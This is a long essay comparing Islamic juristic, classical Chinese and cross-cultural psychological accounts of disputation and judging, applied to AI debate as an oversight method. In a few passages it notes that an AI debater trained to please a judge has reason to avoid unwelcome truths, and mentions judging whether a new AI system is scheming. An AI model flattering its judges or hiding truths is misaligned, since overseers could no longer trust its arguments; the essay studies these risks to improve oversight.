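Jurists also asked whether only one ruling is right when the sources don't settle a matter and *mujtahids* (jurists qualified to derive rulings from the sources) disagree. *The Classical Juristic Debate on Whether Every Mujtahid was Correct* (2023) describes two answers.

Most scholars held that only one answer is correct and that God knows it. Since people can't be certain which one it is, they should respect every ruling by a qualified jurist (*mujtahid*) who has tried as hard as possible to find it. Other scholars held that every *mujtahid* is correct, meaning that an open question has no right answer to discover. A jurist could still go wrong by ignoring the evidence, and an unqualified person's opinion didn't count.

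In practice, both groups tolerated disagreement on open questions, but they would describe a debate differently. On the majority view, the debaters are looking for a correct ruling that exists whether or not they find it, and the verdict is a fallible estimate. On the other view, a debate can eliminate rulings that conflict with a text or rest on a cause that fails elsewhere. Two rulings may still survive every objection, and a judge who has to pick one can then only express a preference.

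This affects what developers could learn from judges who disagree. If a question has one right answer, at least one judge is wrong, and pooling many verdicts may help as long as the judges don't all make the same mistake. If it has no right answer, pooling shows only which view is more common among the judges, and training on the result teaches an AI system to argue for that view. Whether a new AI system is scheming clearly has a right answer, even if nobody can check it, but it is less clear that how much a person owes an ageing parent has one. Experiments that rely on an answer key can't show what a protocol does when there is no right answer.

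### Winning, objecting and choosing a question

Earlier manuals of dialectic listed specific signs of defeat, much as the Nyāyasūtra did. Oruç, drawing on Miller, counts eleven, including silence, changing the subject and failing to apply one's own cause to a similar case. Taşköprüzade's only test is whether a debater can still make an admissible reply, so a claimant with a true thesis can lose, as in Nyāya.

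Whether a reply is admissible depends on the speaker's role, the stage of the debate and what the other side has already conceded. Taşköprüzade adds nine rules of conduct. Debaters should not be too brief or too long-winded, and should avoid unfamiliar or ambiguous words. They shouldn't attack a point before they understand it, and may ask the other side to repeat it. They should keep to the subject and not laugh, shout or belittle their opponent. They should also avoid debating people of high rank, presumably because deference would make it harder to object.

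People can debate only claims that can be right or wrong. An order or a plea makes no claim, but a statement that the law requires an act does. Many writers let a questioner attack a definition only for covering too much or too little, or for leading to an absurdity. Nobody may debate a legal question that the sources clearly settle, or demand proof of what is evident.

Al-Baġdādī, who wrote on dialectic in the eleventh century, held that a person may follow a scholar's ruling in law, but that in theology everyone must verify the argument for themselves. Legal conclusions also remained open to revision. Rahman and Young note that jurists could agree on the cause of a ruling and later start the whole process again.

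## Chinese arguments about whether a judge can settle a dispute

Taşköprüzade left debaters to recognise for themselves when a premise was beyond dispute. Chinese philosophers of the Warring States period (479–221 BCE) had earlier argued about whether a third person could settle a dispute for the debaters. Their word for disputation, *biàn*, also means drawing distinctions. *Distinctions, judgment, and reasoning in classical Chinese thought* (Fraser, 2012) argues that the two senses are connected, because these philosophers saw debate as an attempt to settle what kind of thing something is.

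The later Mohists, anonymous followers of the philosopher Mozi, gave the most precise account. They probably compiled their Canons, a set of very short statements with slightly longer explanations, between the late fourth and mid third century BCE.

### Ox or not ox

The Mohists define disputation as a contest over a pair of contradictory claims, as when one person calls an animal an ox and another says it isn't one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mohist Canons* (2005) explains that everything is either ox or non-ox, so at least one of the claims must fit the animal, and nothing is both, so at least one must fail. The speaker whose claim fits wins.

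Winning therefore doesn't depend on how anyone reacts. If the animal is an ox, the person who says so wins even after arguing badly and convincing nobody. A Nyāya debater or an AI debater who argued that badly could lose even with a true thesis.

The Mohists argued that a contest without a winner isn't disputation, in reply to people who held that disputation has no winner. If one person calls an animal an ox and another calls it a horse, both may be wrong, but if one says it is an ox and the other says it isn't, one of them must be right. This is a good answer to the claim that such disputes have no correct side, but it doesn't show that anyone can find out which side is correct.

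The vacation debate isn't disputation by the Mohist definition, because the best choice might be neither Alaska nor Bali, just as an animal might be neither an ox nor a horse. A debate over whether a proposed solution to a programming problem is correct does qualify.

The Mohists also noticed a dispute that looks well formed but has no answer. Suppose someone claims that "oxen-and-horses", meaning all the oxen and horses taken together, are oxen because part of the total is oxen. An opponent can deny this for an equally good reason, that part of the total isn't oxen.

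### Models and comparisons

To find out whether a claim fits, the Mohists compare the thing with a *fǎ*, a model or standard for its kind. The model may be an idea, a measuring tool or a typical example. Some things, such as circles, must match it exactly. Others need to match only in the relevant respect, so a man counts as swarthy because of his skin, whatever the colour of his hair or eyes. Debaters must also choose features that distinguish one kind from another. Teeth and tails don't distinguish oxen from horses, because both have them, and horns aren't reliable, because some cattle have none.

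A debater supports a claim with an "explanation", which needs no set form and may be a single example. One Mohist essay, the "Lesser Selection", describes four ways of arguing:

- *Analogy.* The debater clarifies one thing by comparing it with another.
- *Paralleling.* The debater lines up sentences of the same form. Anyone who accepts that white horses are horses, and that riding white horses is riding horses, should accept the same about black horses.
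- *Pulling.* The debater cites something the opponent has already accepted and asks how the present case differs. This moves the burden of proof to the opponent.
- *Pushing.* The debater proposes a claim on the grounds that it is the same as one the opponent accepts.

The essay also has a rule of fairness. Debaters who rely on a kind of reason may not reject it when the other side uses it, and they may not demand from the other side what their own case lacks.

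The Mohists warned that all four methods can mislead, and one of their own arguments shows how. They condemned killing people but supported executing robbers, and critics pointed out that robbers are people. The Mohists answered with parallels. They said that killing robbers isn't killing people, though robbers are people, just as getting into a boat isn't getting into wood, though boats are wood. They never explained why the robber case is like the boat case and not the white horse case, and a critic who disagreed would have had no model to check.

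A debate about whether a new AI system is scheming can end at the same kind of question when the answer depends on how closely a stand-in model resembles that system.

These texts are also the best evidence that China had a tradition of logical argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the later Mohists "decisively refute" the once widespread view that ancient Chinese thinkers took no interest in logic. Fraser also warns against reading Greek or modern logic into their work. The Mohists studied how far a comparison can be trusted. They used versions of the laws of non-contradiction and excluded middle but did not study either one, and they had no theory of deductive proof. Fraser endorses a more general point by the philosopher Chad Hansen, that people who systematically broke the basic rules of logic could not understand each other. The claim that China had no tradition of logical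 argument was therefore never plausible, whatever modern experiments with Chinese participants find about attitudes to contradiction.

### Zhuangzi's four judges

Fraser describes the Mohist view of distinctions as the mainstream one, and the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic, as a reaction against it. The Mohists probably criticized the Daoists too. Gao (2021), in *On the Mohist Critique of Other Pre-Qin Schools of Philosophy*, reports a view that the later Mohists directed their criticism mainly at Daoists such as Zhuangzi and at thinkers they regarded as sophists.

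The argument about judges comes in the second chapter, *Discussion on Making All Things Equal*, where Zhuangzi gives it to a character named Zhang Wuzi. Suppose you and I argue and you beat me. Does that make you right and me wrong? If the two of us can't tell, we need someone else, and in the translation by Watson (*The Complete Works of Zhuangzi*, 2013) Zhang Wuzi asks, "Whom shall we get to decide what is right?" He considers four candidates:

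1. *A judge who agrees with you.* Such a judge has already taken your side and can't decide fairly.
2. *A judge who agrees with me.* The same objection applies in the other direction.
3. *A judge who agrees with both of us.* This judge has no basis for preferring either.
4. *A judge who disagrees with both of us.* This judge has a third opinion and would be measuring us both against it.

For the last two, Zhang Wuzi only repeats his question, so the reasons given here are a reconstruction. In the vacation debate, the four judges might be a beach lover, a hiker, someone who would enjoy either trip, and someone who thinks the traveller should stay at home and save money. Adding another judge to assess the first doesn't help, because that person will also hold one of the four views. Zhang Wuzi concludes that nobody can decide for anybody else, and he advises us to forget the distinction and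 stop arguing.

### How good is the argument?

The four cases cover every opinion a judge could have about the two claims, but they leave out a judge who doesn't have one yet. The judges in the New York experiment hadn't read the story, and they came to agree with one debater because of what they read in the debate. Zhang Wuzi's objection depends on the judge already agreeing. He also says that if the two people arguing don't know the answer, other people must be even more in the dark. That may be true, but someone who doesn't know an answer can often still check a reason for it.

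A judge with an opinion can do this too. Someone who expects to find seven primes from 1 to 16 can still divide 15 by 3 and change their mind. Zhang Wuzi also argues that if right were really right, it would differ so clearly from wrong that nobody would need to argue. The primes are a counterexample to this as well, because a count of the primes among 2^100 numbers is either right or wrong, but nobody can tell which by looking at it.

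The argument is much harder to answer if it is about standards instead of opinions. A judge with no view about Bali may still have a view about whether a plan with no margin for delay is a bad plan. If the debaters disagree about that, a judge who shares one debater's standard favours that debater. A judge who accepts both standards has to weigh them in a way the debaters never agreed on, and a judge who accepts neither has to apply a third, because nobody can judge without a standard. Experimenters can find judges who are neutral about the answer, but a judge is neutral about standards only if both debaters accept the standards the judge uses.

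That still allows for debates in which the debaters and the judge share some checks. They might all accept that division shows whether 15 is prime, even if they agree on little else. A shared check can still be unreliable, since three people can trust the same faulty scale.

One Mohist reply would be that Zhang Wuzi has misunderstood winning. If you argue better than I do but your claim doesn't fit the facts, you haven't won. On this view, a judge only reports who won, and may be wrong. This preserves the idea of a right answer, but it doesn't much help a developer who has only the judge's report.

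The second reply is to test claims against a model. The early Mohists used three: the deeds of past sage-kings, what people perceive, and practical benefit. Zhuangzi could ask who chose these. The early Mohists counted wealth, a large population and social order as benefits, but a hermit might not. In the same chapter, a character called Wang Ni says that people who sleep in damp places wake with aching backs, while loaches (a kind of fish) do not. He asks which of them knows the proper place to live.

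The loach isn't a serious problem for the Mohists, who can say that damp places are bad *for people* to sleep in, and that this claim either fits the facts or doesn't. Adding the missing condition works whenever two sides seem to disagree only because one of them left it out. It doesn't work for two travellers who agree on every fact about the passport office but disagree about how much risk is reasonable.

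### Xunzi on when to dispute

Xunzi, a Confucian philosopher of the third century BCE, insisted that a gentleman must engage in disputation. He reasoned that with the sage-kings gone and the world in disorder, a gentleman could only argue against bad doctrines, because he had no power to suppress them and no punishments to deter them.

Xunzi put disputation last. People should first name the thing they are talking about. If that doesn't make them understood, they should try to agree on what they are referring to. If that fails, they should explain their reasons, and only then dispute. He considered disputing without explaining mere quarrelling.

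His treatment of honour shows how an earlier step can end an argument. He distinguished moral honour from the honour of high status, and a person can have either without the other. Two people arguing over whether a virtuous outcast is "honourable" may have nothing left to dispute once they separate the two meanings. The early Buddhists recommended an analytical answer to similar questions.

Xunzi wanted disputation to produce agreement on which names apply to which things, so that people could follow the right way of life and those in authority could give precise guidance. He held that social conventions determine which things count as alike, but that these conventions aren't arbitrary, because they rest on natural human dispositions, tradition, political decisions, and what works in keeping order. This suggests another answer to Zhuangzi, that a community can create the shared standards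 its judges need. In a list of his rivals' blind spots, which Stanford University's *Xúnzĭ* reproduces in Chinese, Xunzi says that Zhuangzi was so preoccupied with Heaven that he didn't understand the human. But such conventions help only the people who share them, and they give the authorities a large say in what counts as correct.

Other writers of the period were more concerned with how people argued. *The Annals of Lü Buwei*, a third-century compendium, complains of students who ignore the facts and "strive to demolish each other". In a passage attributed to the philosopher Zou Yan and translated by Fraser, good disputers keep different kinds of things apart, make clear what they are talking about and share what they know. The winner then keeps the position he defended, and the loser gets what he was looking for. Bad disputers complicate their language, twist the other side's words with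 trick analogies and compete to be the last to stop. In a zero-sum AI debate the loser gains nothing, so neither debater has a reason of its own to argue like the good disputers.

### When the judge is a king

Much of this disputation took place at court, where advisers tried to influence policy and the person judging an argument could also be the person it criticised. Several famous disputers had political careers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *School of Names* identifies Hui Shi as a government minister and Gongsun Long, known for arguing that a white horse is not a horse, as a political adviser.

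One solution was "pulling", which here meant using the ruler's own words or deeds as premises. The Confucian philosopher Mencius wanted King Xuan to admit that he could care for his people. He asked whether the king would believe a man who said he could lift a heavy weight but not a feather, and the king said no. Mencius then reminded him that he had once spared a frightened ox from sacrifice. He argued that if the king's kindness could reach an ox, which is hard, the king must be able to extend it to his subjects, which is easier.

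Hui Shi refused a king in the same way. In a story from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to School of Names*, the king wanted to give him the state, arguing that this would discourage greed and ambition. Hui Shi replied that a commoner's refusal would discourage them even more.

Han Fei, who died in 233 BCE, thought the main difficulty in persuasion was the listener. The book that bears his name compares a ruler to a dragon. In Moody's translation in *with the Boss, Your Spouse, Your Lover*, someone who humours the dragon can ride it, but it kills anyone who touches the large scales under its throat. The persuader's skill lies in knowing what will anger the ruler.

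He also tells of a courtier, Mi Zixia, who took the ruler's coach without permission for his mother's sake, a crime that could have cost him his feet. The ruler praised his devotion. Another time, Mi Zixia bit into a peach and gave the ruler the rest, which the ruler took as a sign of love. After Mi Zixia lost his looks and gave offence, the ruler cited both acts against him. ICAR's *Difficulties in the way of persuasion* reproduces the story's conclusion, that the acts had not changed but the ruler's love had turned to hate.

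Han Fei accepted that a persuader might have to conceal things, but *Being Worthy of Persuasion* argues that he permitted deception and secrecy only under specific moral and political conditions. Even so, a ruler whose advisers all avoid the same subjects will hear a distorted set of reasons. Like those advisers, an AI debater trained to please a judge has a reason to avoid unwelcome truths, and so does its opponent.

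### Who wins, how, and over what

For the Mohists, the winner of a dispute is the person whose claim fits the thing being argued about. Xunzi looks for agreement on the correct use of names. At court, an argument succeeded if the ruler accepted it. Zhuangzi denies that winning shows who is right.

The Mohists allow almost any comparison, as long as debaters apply the same demands to both sides and choose features that really separate the kinds of things being compared. Xunzi adds that debaters must explain their reasons. Neither makes the arguments a debater may use depend on the listener's rank, though court customs did in practice.

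The Mohists thought disputation could help with nearly everything, including politics, ethics and natural science, as long as the two claims contradicted each other. Xunzi would first try to clear up any misunderstanding. Zhuangzi's sage argues about much less. He accepts that things exist beyond the world but doesn't theorize about them. He theorizes about things within the world but doesn't debate them. He will debate the chronicles of the former kings, but even then he doesn't draw distinctions.

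## Experiments on contradiction and compromise across countries

The best-known experiments on how people in China and elsewhere weigh opposing claims today come from Peng and Nisbett's *Culture, Dialectics, and Reasoning About Contradiction* (1999). The two psychologists distinguish four responses to an apparent contradiction. People can pretend it isn't there, distrust both claims, decide that one is right and the other wrong, or find some truth in each. AI debate normally requires the third response. Peng and Nisbett call the fourth "dialectical" and expected it to be more common among Chinese people because, they argue, Chinese folk beliefs present the world as changing, interconnected and full of contradictions.

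### Proverbs, conflicts and arguments

Their first two studies used proverbs. A dialectical proverb contains a contradiction ("Too humble is half proud"), while an ordinary one doesn't ("One against all is certain to fall"). About 12% of the proverbs in a Chinese collection were dialectical, against fewer than 3% in an American one. At the University of Michigan, 70 white American students and 41 students from Taiwan rated 26 proverbs on familiarity, clarity, how much they liked them and how often they used them. The students from Taiwan preferred the dialectical Chinese proverbs, and the Americans preferred the ordinary American ones.

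To test whether each group simply preferred proverbs it had grown up with, Peng and Nisbett gave 16 Yiddish proverbs to 32 Chinese and 34 non-Jewish white American graduate students in the natural sciences. The Chinese students rated the dialectical proverbs higher than the Americans did, and the two groups rated the rest similarly.

This result has not held up well. *On the Universality of Argumentative Reasoning* (Mercier, 2011) attributes it to some other difference between the proverbs and cites a failed replication. In the replication, 34 white American and 19 East Asian students rated the same Yiddish proverbs for liking, wisdom, poetic quality and familiarity. Both groups liked the dialectical ones better by about the same amount. When they rated 20 new proverbs, chosen so that the dialectical and ordinary ones sounded equally poetic, neither group preferred either kind.

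The students found the dialectical Yiddish proverbs slightly more poetic, but this explains only part of their preference, because both groups still preferred these proverbs after the researchers adjusted for it. The preference shrank when the researchers adjusted instead for how wise the proverbs seemed. Apparently people in both groups like a paradox when they think it is wise. With 19 people in one group, the replication could reliably detect only a large difference. The researchers argued from their effect sizes, however, that the small sample wasn't why they had found no difference.

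In the third study, the same 66 graduate students read about two conflicts. In one, three women have grown-up daughters who reject their values. In the other, three college students complain that tests and grades have taken the fun out of learning. The participants wrote down how each problem had arisen and what the people should do. Coders counted an answer as dialectical if it addressed both sides and sought a compromise. For the conflict between mothers and daughters, 72% of the Chinese answers and 26% of the American ones were dialectical. For the college students' complaint, about half of the Chinese answers and 12% of the American ones were.

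Mercier suggests instead that Chinese participants may have had more respect for parents and for hard work at school, and so found more to say for the side that the Americans dismissed. They would then have compromised on these two topics without being any more tolerant of contradiction in general. The task also differs from most AI debates so far, because nobody had to decide whether a claim was true.

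The fourth study is closer to judging, because the same students chose the more persuasive of two arguments and the one they liked more. Both arguments in a pair led to the same conclusion. One pair was against Aristotle's view that heavier things fall faster. The logical argument, adapted from Galileo, places a heavy body on top of a light one. Together they weigh more than the heavy body alone, so they should fall faster, but the light body should also act as a brake, so they should fall more slowly. Since they can't do both, Aristotle was wrong. The dialectical argument is that he ignored the surroundings, and that a body in windy weather and another in still air will fall differently whatever they weigh. The other pair concerned the existence of God.

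Each student could choose the dialectical argument up to four times. The Chinese students did so 2.22 times on average and the Americans 1.56 times. The Americans clearly preferred the logical arguments. The Chinese students chose the dialectical ones about 56% of the time, which, with 32 people, isn't clearly different from an even split.

Preferring the dialectical arguments also doesn't require tolerating contradiction. The argument about the weather is poor physics, but it doesn't contradict itself. Mercier, citing another critic, notes that the "logical" argument for God arguably does, because it starts from the premise that nothing can be the cause of its own existence and ends with a being who carries the reason for his existence in himself. The study may show that some people give more weight to context when they assess an argument, so a debater who isolates one variable and a debater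 who points out everything left out may appeal to different judges. But Mercier thinks two topics as culturally loaded as these are too few to support a general conclusion.

### Two opposed findings

The fifth study tested how seeing two opposing claims together, as a debate judge does, affects belief. Peng and Nisbett wrote five pairs of short research findings. In one pair, a social psychologist says that young adults who feel close to their families have more satisfying relationships, while a developmental psychologist says that adolescents with weaker family ties are generally more mature. The other pairs were about smoking and weight, eating meat, the early release of older prisoners, and global warming.

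The participants were 102 students at Michigan and 136 at Beijing University. Some read only one finding from each pair, and others read both. All rated how strongly they believed each finding they read, from 1 to 9. The ratings from those who read only one finding served as a baseline, and on every topic the two nationalities agreed about which finding was more plausible.

Reading both sides changed the ratings in different ways:

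- *American students* believed the more plausible finding more strongly than those who had read it alone. Their belief in the less plausible one didn't change.
- *Chinese students* believed the more plausible finding less strongly and the less plausible one more strongly, so that the two ratings moved closer together.

Peng and Nisbett regard both patterns as mistakes. Evidence against a claim shouldn't make people more confident in it, as it did for the Americans, and an implausible claim shouldn't seem more believable to someone who has just read evidence for a more plausible rival. If these results are right, neither group provides a neutral standard for measuring the other's bias.

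The pairs weren't true contradictions, however, because a person from a close family could have better relationships and a person from a looser one could be more mature. By the later Mohists' definition, these pairs wouldn't count as disputation. Peng and Nisbett chose such pairs to leave room for a dialectical answer. The study therefore shows how people treat claims that seem to conflict, but it doesn't show that anyone would accept both "the program is correct" and "the program isn't correct".

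Mercier suggests that interest in the topic could explain the results. People who care about a question tend to examine the arguments and may find that one is better, while people who don't care tend to rely on simple cues, such as the authority of the source. Two psychologists have about equal authority, so a reader with little interest would give their findings similar ratings. If the topics mattered less to students in Beijing than to students in Michigan, the results would look like a difference in reasoning. Mercier reports that when he and his colleagues varied how interesting the topics were in preliminary experiments, Western participants showed the "Chinese" pattern and Chinese participants the "Western" one.

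Mercier, Zhang and colleagues (2015) later ran a fuller test in *Do Easterners and Westerners Treat Contradiction Differently?* They examined alternative explanations for two of Peng and Nisbett's experiments and added a new experiment. Across the three experiments, Chinese and French participants behaved similarly, and the original differences did not appear. Americans could still differ from both groups, but Peng and Nisbett's claim was about Westerners in general.

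The source of a contradiction may also matter. In *Dealing with contradiction in a communicative context*, Van der Henst, Mercier and colleagues studied how people respond when someone else contradicts them. They expected people everywhere to be cautious, because the other person may be trying to deceive them. Japanese and French participants did show the same bias towards their own position. AI debate is similar in that the judge knows at least one speaker may be misleading, but the judge is a third party and may have no position to defend.

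A 2010 review, *Cultural Differences in Expectations of Change and Tolerance for Contradiction*, concludes that a substantial number of studies have replicated and extended Peng and Nisbett's core finding. It describes the finding broadly, as the claim that people differ in how far they see the world as contradictory and constantly changing, and that dialectical thinkers are more common in East Asia. That broad claim could be true even if the proverb and belief-rating results are unreliable.

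### Formal rules and intuition

Researchers have also studied what people do when a formal rule conflicts with their intuition. For example, the argument "All birds can fly; penguins are birds; therefore penguins can fly" is logically valid because the conclusion follows from the premises, but most people know the conclusion is false. In *Cultural Preferences for Formal versus Intuitive Reasoning* (2002), Norenzayan, Nisbett and colleagues set up conflicts of this general kind in four studies of categories, concepts and deduction with European American, Asian American, Chinese and Korean university students.

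European Americans were more willing than Chinese and Korean students to set intuition aside and follow the rule. Asian Americans either matched the European Americans or fell between them and the East Asian students, which suggests that upbringing and schooling matter more than ancestry. According to Mercier, the researchers acknowledged that the groups performed equally well when rule and intuition didn't conflict. They didn't conclude that one group was better at logic. Mercier also points out that in one study, Korean students behaved like the Americans once the experimenters made the relevant feature more noticeable.

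Critics whom Mercier cites looked more closely at the deduction results and found that Korean students were less likely than European Americans to call an argument valid. Someone with that tendency rejects more invalid arguments but also more valid ones. When the critics combined both kinds of correct answer, European Americans were no better than Koreans at telling valid everyday arguments from invalid ones.

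The same distinction applies to judges in an AI debate. Two groups of judges may accept different numbers of arguments because one tells good arguments from bad ones more accurately, or because one demands more before accepting any. Better training might help in the first case. In the second, the groups apply different burdens of proof. To find out which case applies, experimenters would need to compare the groups' errors on true and false answers separately.

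### Average differences and individual judges

*The Dialectical Self Around the World* (2026), a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier studies) co-written by Peng, is the largest international comparison so far. It combines 139 studies with 23,629 participants in 28 countries. South Korea, Taiwan, Japan, China and Hong Kong scored highest, with little sign of change over two decades, according to *East Asian countries lead the world in embracing contradiction and change* (Setionago, 2026).

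According to UC Santa Barbara's *Culture plays key role in people comfortable with contradiction and change*, many English-speaking Western countries scored near the middle on dialectical thinking and Latin American countries tended to score lower, so the results don't divide neatly into East and West. Dialectical thinking was also unrelated to collectivism, the tendency to put the group before the individual, so one can't be used to measure the other. Most participants were university students, many countries contributed only one or a few studies, and much of Africa and South Asia was missing.

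The meta-analysis also relies on a questionnaire about how contradictory and changeable people think they are, which is different from measuring how they judge. Someone can feel happy and sad at once and still insist that a computer program either works or doesn't.

Even a reliable difference between countries may reveal little about one person. Peng and Nisbett printed the averages and spreads for their fourth study, so we can estimate how much the two groups overlap. The averages, 2.22 and 1.56, differ by about 0.62 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how much people within a group differ from each other. If the scores follow roughly bell-shaped curves, the two curves overlap by about 76%. A randomly chosen Chinese participant would score higher than a randomly chosen participant from the other group about 67% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups were identical.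 With only 66 people, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.1 standard deviations.

The conflict between mothers and daughters produced one of the largest differences between the Chinese and American students. Even so, about nine of the 32 Chinese students gave a non-dialectical answer, and about nine of the 34 Americans gave a dialectical one. Guessing each student's answer from their nationality would have been wrong for about 18 of the 66. Mercier quotes other researchers as saying that, in studies of how people handle conflict, "high within-group variance often swamps between-group variance".

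Circumstances can also affect people within one group. *Do Experiences Studying Abroad Promote Dialectical Thinking?* (2020) reports that Chinese international students who had just been prompted to think about studying abroad found both sides of contradictory scientific statements more convincing. Peng and Nisbett, by contrast, thought exposure to Western ideas had probably reduced the differences they found. Their Chinese participants were all students and, except in the fifth study, lived in the United States. The 2020 result needs some caution because it depends on priming, in which a brief reminder is supposed to change how people think. Six later experiments in Hong Kong failed to reproduce a well-known cultural priming effect. Mercier's argument that these differences are superficial also relies partly on priming.

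Kim and Markman propose in *The effect of cultural differences in fear of isolation on dialectical reasoning* that East Asians prefer dialectical reasoning because they fear isolation more. If so, judges from different cultures might differ less when they vote privately than when their colleagues can see their verdicts.

Average differences between countries can still do harm. Suppose that in a close debate 55% of judges in one country favour Alice, and 45% in another. Knowing a judge's country hardly helps to predict their verdict, but a majority vote of 101 independent judges would favour Alice about 84% of the time in the first country and 16% in the second. Training on thousands of verdicts can magnify a small difference in the same way, because a debater can learn to use one kind of argument more often even if it gives only a slight advantage.

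### From moderate ratings to verdicts

None of these experiments asked people to choose a winner between two opposing claims. In Peng and Nisbett's fourth study, both arguments supported the same conclusion, and in their fifth, participants rated each finding separately. Any effect on debate verdicts is therefore inferred, and would depend on what the judge has to report.

Suppose a judge who tends to see truth in both sides ends a debate 60% confident in an answer, while another judge ends it 90% confident in the same answer. Both choose the same winner, so developers who record only the verdict won't see the difference. If they use the judge's confidence as the reward, the winning debater gets a lower reward from the first judge.

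Moderation is sometimes the better strategy. Under the New York experiment's scoring rule, ignoring the penalty for length, a right answer scores −0.74 for the moderate judge and −0.15 for the confident one. A wrong answer scores −1.32 for the moderate judge and −3.32 for the confident one. The confident judge does better overall only if right more than about 77% of the time. Judges in the New York debates were right 84% of the time, which favors confidence, but moderation could score better on harder questions.

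Moderate judges might also declare more ties where the rules allow it, as they did in the New York experiment. A forced choice hides these ties, because a judge who finds the two sides equally convincing still has to pick one.

Whether moderation would change verdicts is harder to predict. If a judge's ratings of the two answers move closer together but stay in the same order, the winner stays the same. But ratings vary for reasons unrelated to the arguments, such as tiredness or a badly chosen phrase. Suppose a judge rates the right answer one point higher on average, and this gap varies from case to case with a standard deviation of one point. The judge will choose correctly about 84% of the time. If the average gap shrinks to 0.2 points and the variation stays the same, accuracy falls to about 58%. If the variation shrinks in proportion to the gap, accuracy doesn't change.

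The effect on an honest debater also depends on which answer looks more plausible at the start. The American pattern in the fifth study would help the debater defending that answer, while the Chinese pattern of moderation would help the opponent. Moderation therefore helps the liar when the truth is the obvious answer, but it could help the honest debater on a tricky physics problem, where the wrong answer may look more natural.

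Mercier discusses two findings that make it risky to predict a judge's behaviour from nationality. In one set of studies, Chinese participants were more overconfident than Americans, apparently because once they had settled on an answer, they looked mainly for evidence that supported it. We would expect the opposite if they had a general habit of moderation.

In the other, American and Hong Kong participants each chose one of three items, one of which was a compromise between two extremes. The two groups made similar choices unless the experimenters asked for reasons. When asked, Americans chose the extremes more often, and people from Hong Kong tended to choose the compromise. AI debate experiments often ask judges to explain their verdicts, which could bring out a similar difference. A debate with only two permitted answers offers no compromise, so the difference would be more likely to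 appear where judges can award partial credit or write their own answer.

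## Experiments on evidence, expertise and group argument across countries

Peng and Nisbett studied what people do with two claims that seem to conflict. A judge in a debate also has to decide how much a statistic, a story or a professor's opinion should count. Researchers have tested how people weigh such evidence in separate studies, and several of the differences they found are between neighbouring countries in Western Europe.

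### Statistics, stories, explanations and experts

Researchers in this field usually distinguish four kinds of evidence. *The Relative Persuasiveness Of Anecdotal, Statistical, Causal And Expert Evidence* (2002) describes an experiment on the claim that extra streetlights in the Dutch town of Haaksbergen would sharply reduce burglaries. The statistical evidence was a study of 48 Dutch towns where burglaries had fallen by 42% on average. Anecdotal evidence describes a single case, such as one town that put up lights. Causal evidence gives a reason why the claim should be true, such as that burglars don't want witnesses. Expert evidence is a specialist's statement that the claim is true.

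*Cultural differences in the persuasiveness of evidence types and evidence quality* (Hornikx and Hoeken, 2007) compared Dutch and French readers in two experiments with 600 participants each. Nisbett had expected no such differences between Western cultures, because they share a Greek inheritance.

In the first experiment, Dutch participants found statistics the most persuasive, expert and causal evidence about equally persuasive, and anecdotes the least. French participants found experts as persuasive as statistics, and more persuasive than explanations or anecdotes. Experts therefore ranked relatively higher in France. (The debate instructions that Prasad and Nguyen wrote, which put specific statistics above expert testimony, fit the Dutch order better than the French one.)

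An earlier experiment with Dutch participants found statistics, experts and explanations equally persuasive. The order therefore changed about as much between two Dutch samples as between the Dutch and the French, though the materials also differed. When 174 Dutch and French students ranked the four kinds of evidence by how persuasive they expected others to find them, both groups gave the same order: statistics, experts, explanations, anecdotes.

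*Cultural Differences In The Persuasiveness Of Normatively Strong And Normatively Weak Expert Evidence* (Hornikx, 2006) reports a test of how sensitive 300 Dutch and 300 French students, mostly in the arts, were to the quality of evidence. The students rated 20 claims from very improbable to very probable, including a claim that waiters who repeat an order word for word get bigger tips. Ten claims were fillers. The other ten came with strong evidence, weak evidence or none, and the ratings without evidence served as a baseline. A strong expert was a professor in a relevant field, and a weak one was a professor in an irrelevant field. Strong statistics described, for example, 78% of 314 people, and weak ones 35% of 46.

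Strong evidence persuaded the Dutch students more than weak evidence did, whether it came from experts or statistics. Quality made no detectable difference to how persuaded the French students were, although they did notice it. When Hornikx asked them about the professors' expertise, the French students gave the relevant professors 3.0 out of 5 and the irrelevant ones 2.6. The Dutch students gave them 3.3 and 2.3, a gap more than twice as large.

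Hornikx had expected something like this because France scores higher on "power distance", the degree to which people accept that power is unequally distributed. Where people accept this readily, a professor's title might persuade them even outside the professor's own field. But his questionnaires didn't support this explanation, because the two groups scored alike on authoritarianism and on preference for expert information. He also suggests that French schools treat teachers as omniscient. That might explain the influence of professors, but not the French students' indifference to the quality of statistics.

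Hornikx and ter Haar (2013), in *Evidence Quality and Persuasiveness*, found that Germans were not sensitive to the quality of statistical evidence either. Karaslaan, Hohenberger and colleagues (2018), who review this research in *Cross-Cultural Differences in Informal Argumentation*, report that Hornikx and de Best found the same difference over experts between Dutch and Indian participants as between Dutch and French ones.

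The Dutch are the more sensitive group in all three comparisons, so they may be the unusual group. Hornikx took his criteria for strong evidence partly from Dutch argumentation theorists, and he leaves open whether such criteria are universal. If they aren't, the French students may have applied a different standard rather than failed to apply this one.

These experiments also had no opponent to tell the students that the professor worked in the wrong field, which a competent debater would point out first. Since the French students recognised the difference when Hornikx asked about it directly, an opponent's objection might reduce the gap between the two groups of judges.

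### Professors and passers-by in Turkish and English

Karaslaan and colleagues chose Turkish and English because the two languages treat hearsay differently. An English speaker can say "There was a storm" without revealing how they know, while a Turkish speaker has to choose a verb ending that shows whether they saw the storm, inferred it or heard about it.

The participants were 114 students in Ankara and 100 native English speakers recruited online. The English speakers held British or American nationality, and most were probably British, because 71% of the recruitment site's users were. Each participant read 36 short dialogues. In one, Anton "sort of" believes that cloning is no threat to humanity, and Margaret tells him about a professor who thinks it is dangerous. In other versions the source was less reliable, such as a couple interviewed in the street. Participants rated how convinced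 Anton should now be, from 0 to 10. This is close to what a debate judge does, because participants had to assess the strength of the argument rather than give their own opinion on the topic.

| Source | Turkish participants | English-speaking participants |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable, such as a professor in the field | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| Moderately reliable | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| Unreliable, such as a couple in the street | 2.2 | 3.5 |

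Both groups ranked the sources in the same order and trusted professors about equally, but the Turkish participants trusted the other, weaker sources much less.

The verb endings had a smaller effect. Turkish participants gave an average of 3.9 when the wording marked the evidence as first-hand, 3.7 when the wording marked it as hearsay and 3.3 when it was unmarked. English speakers read equivalent phrases, such as "apparently" and "I gather", and their averages hardly changed (4.3, 4.4 and 4.2).

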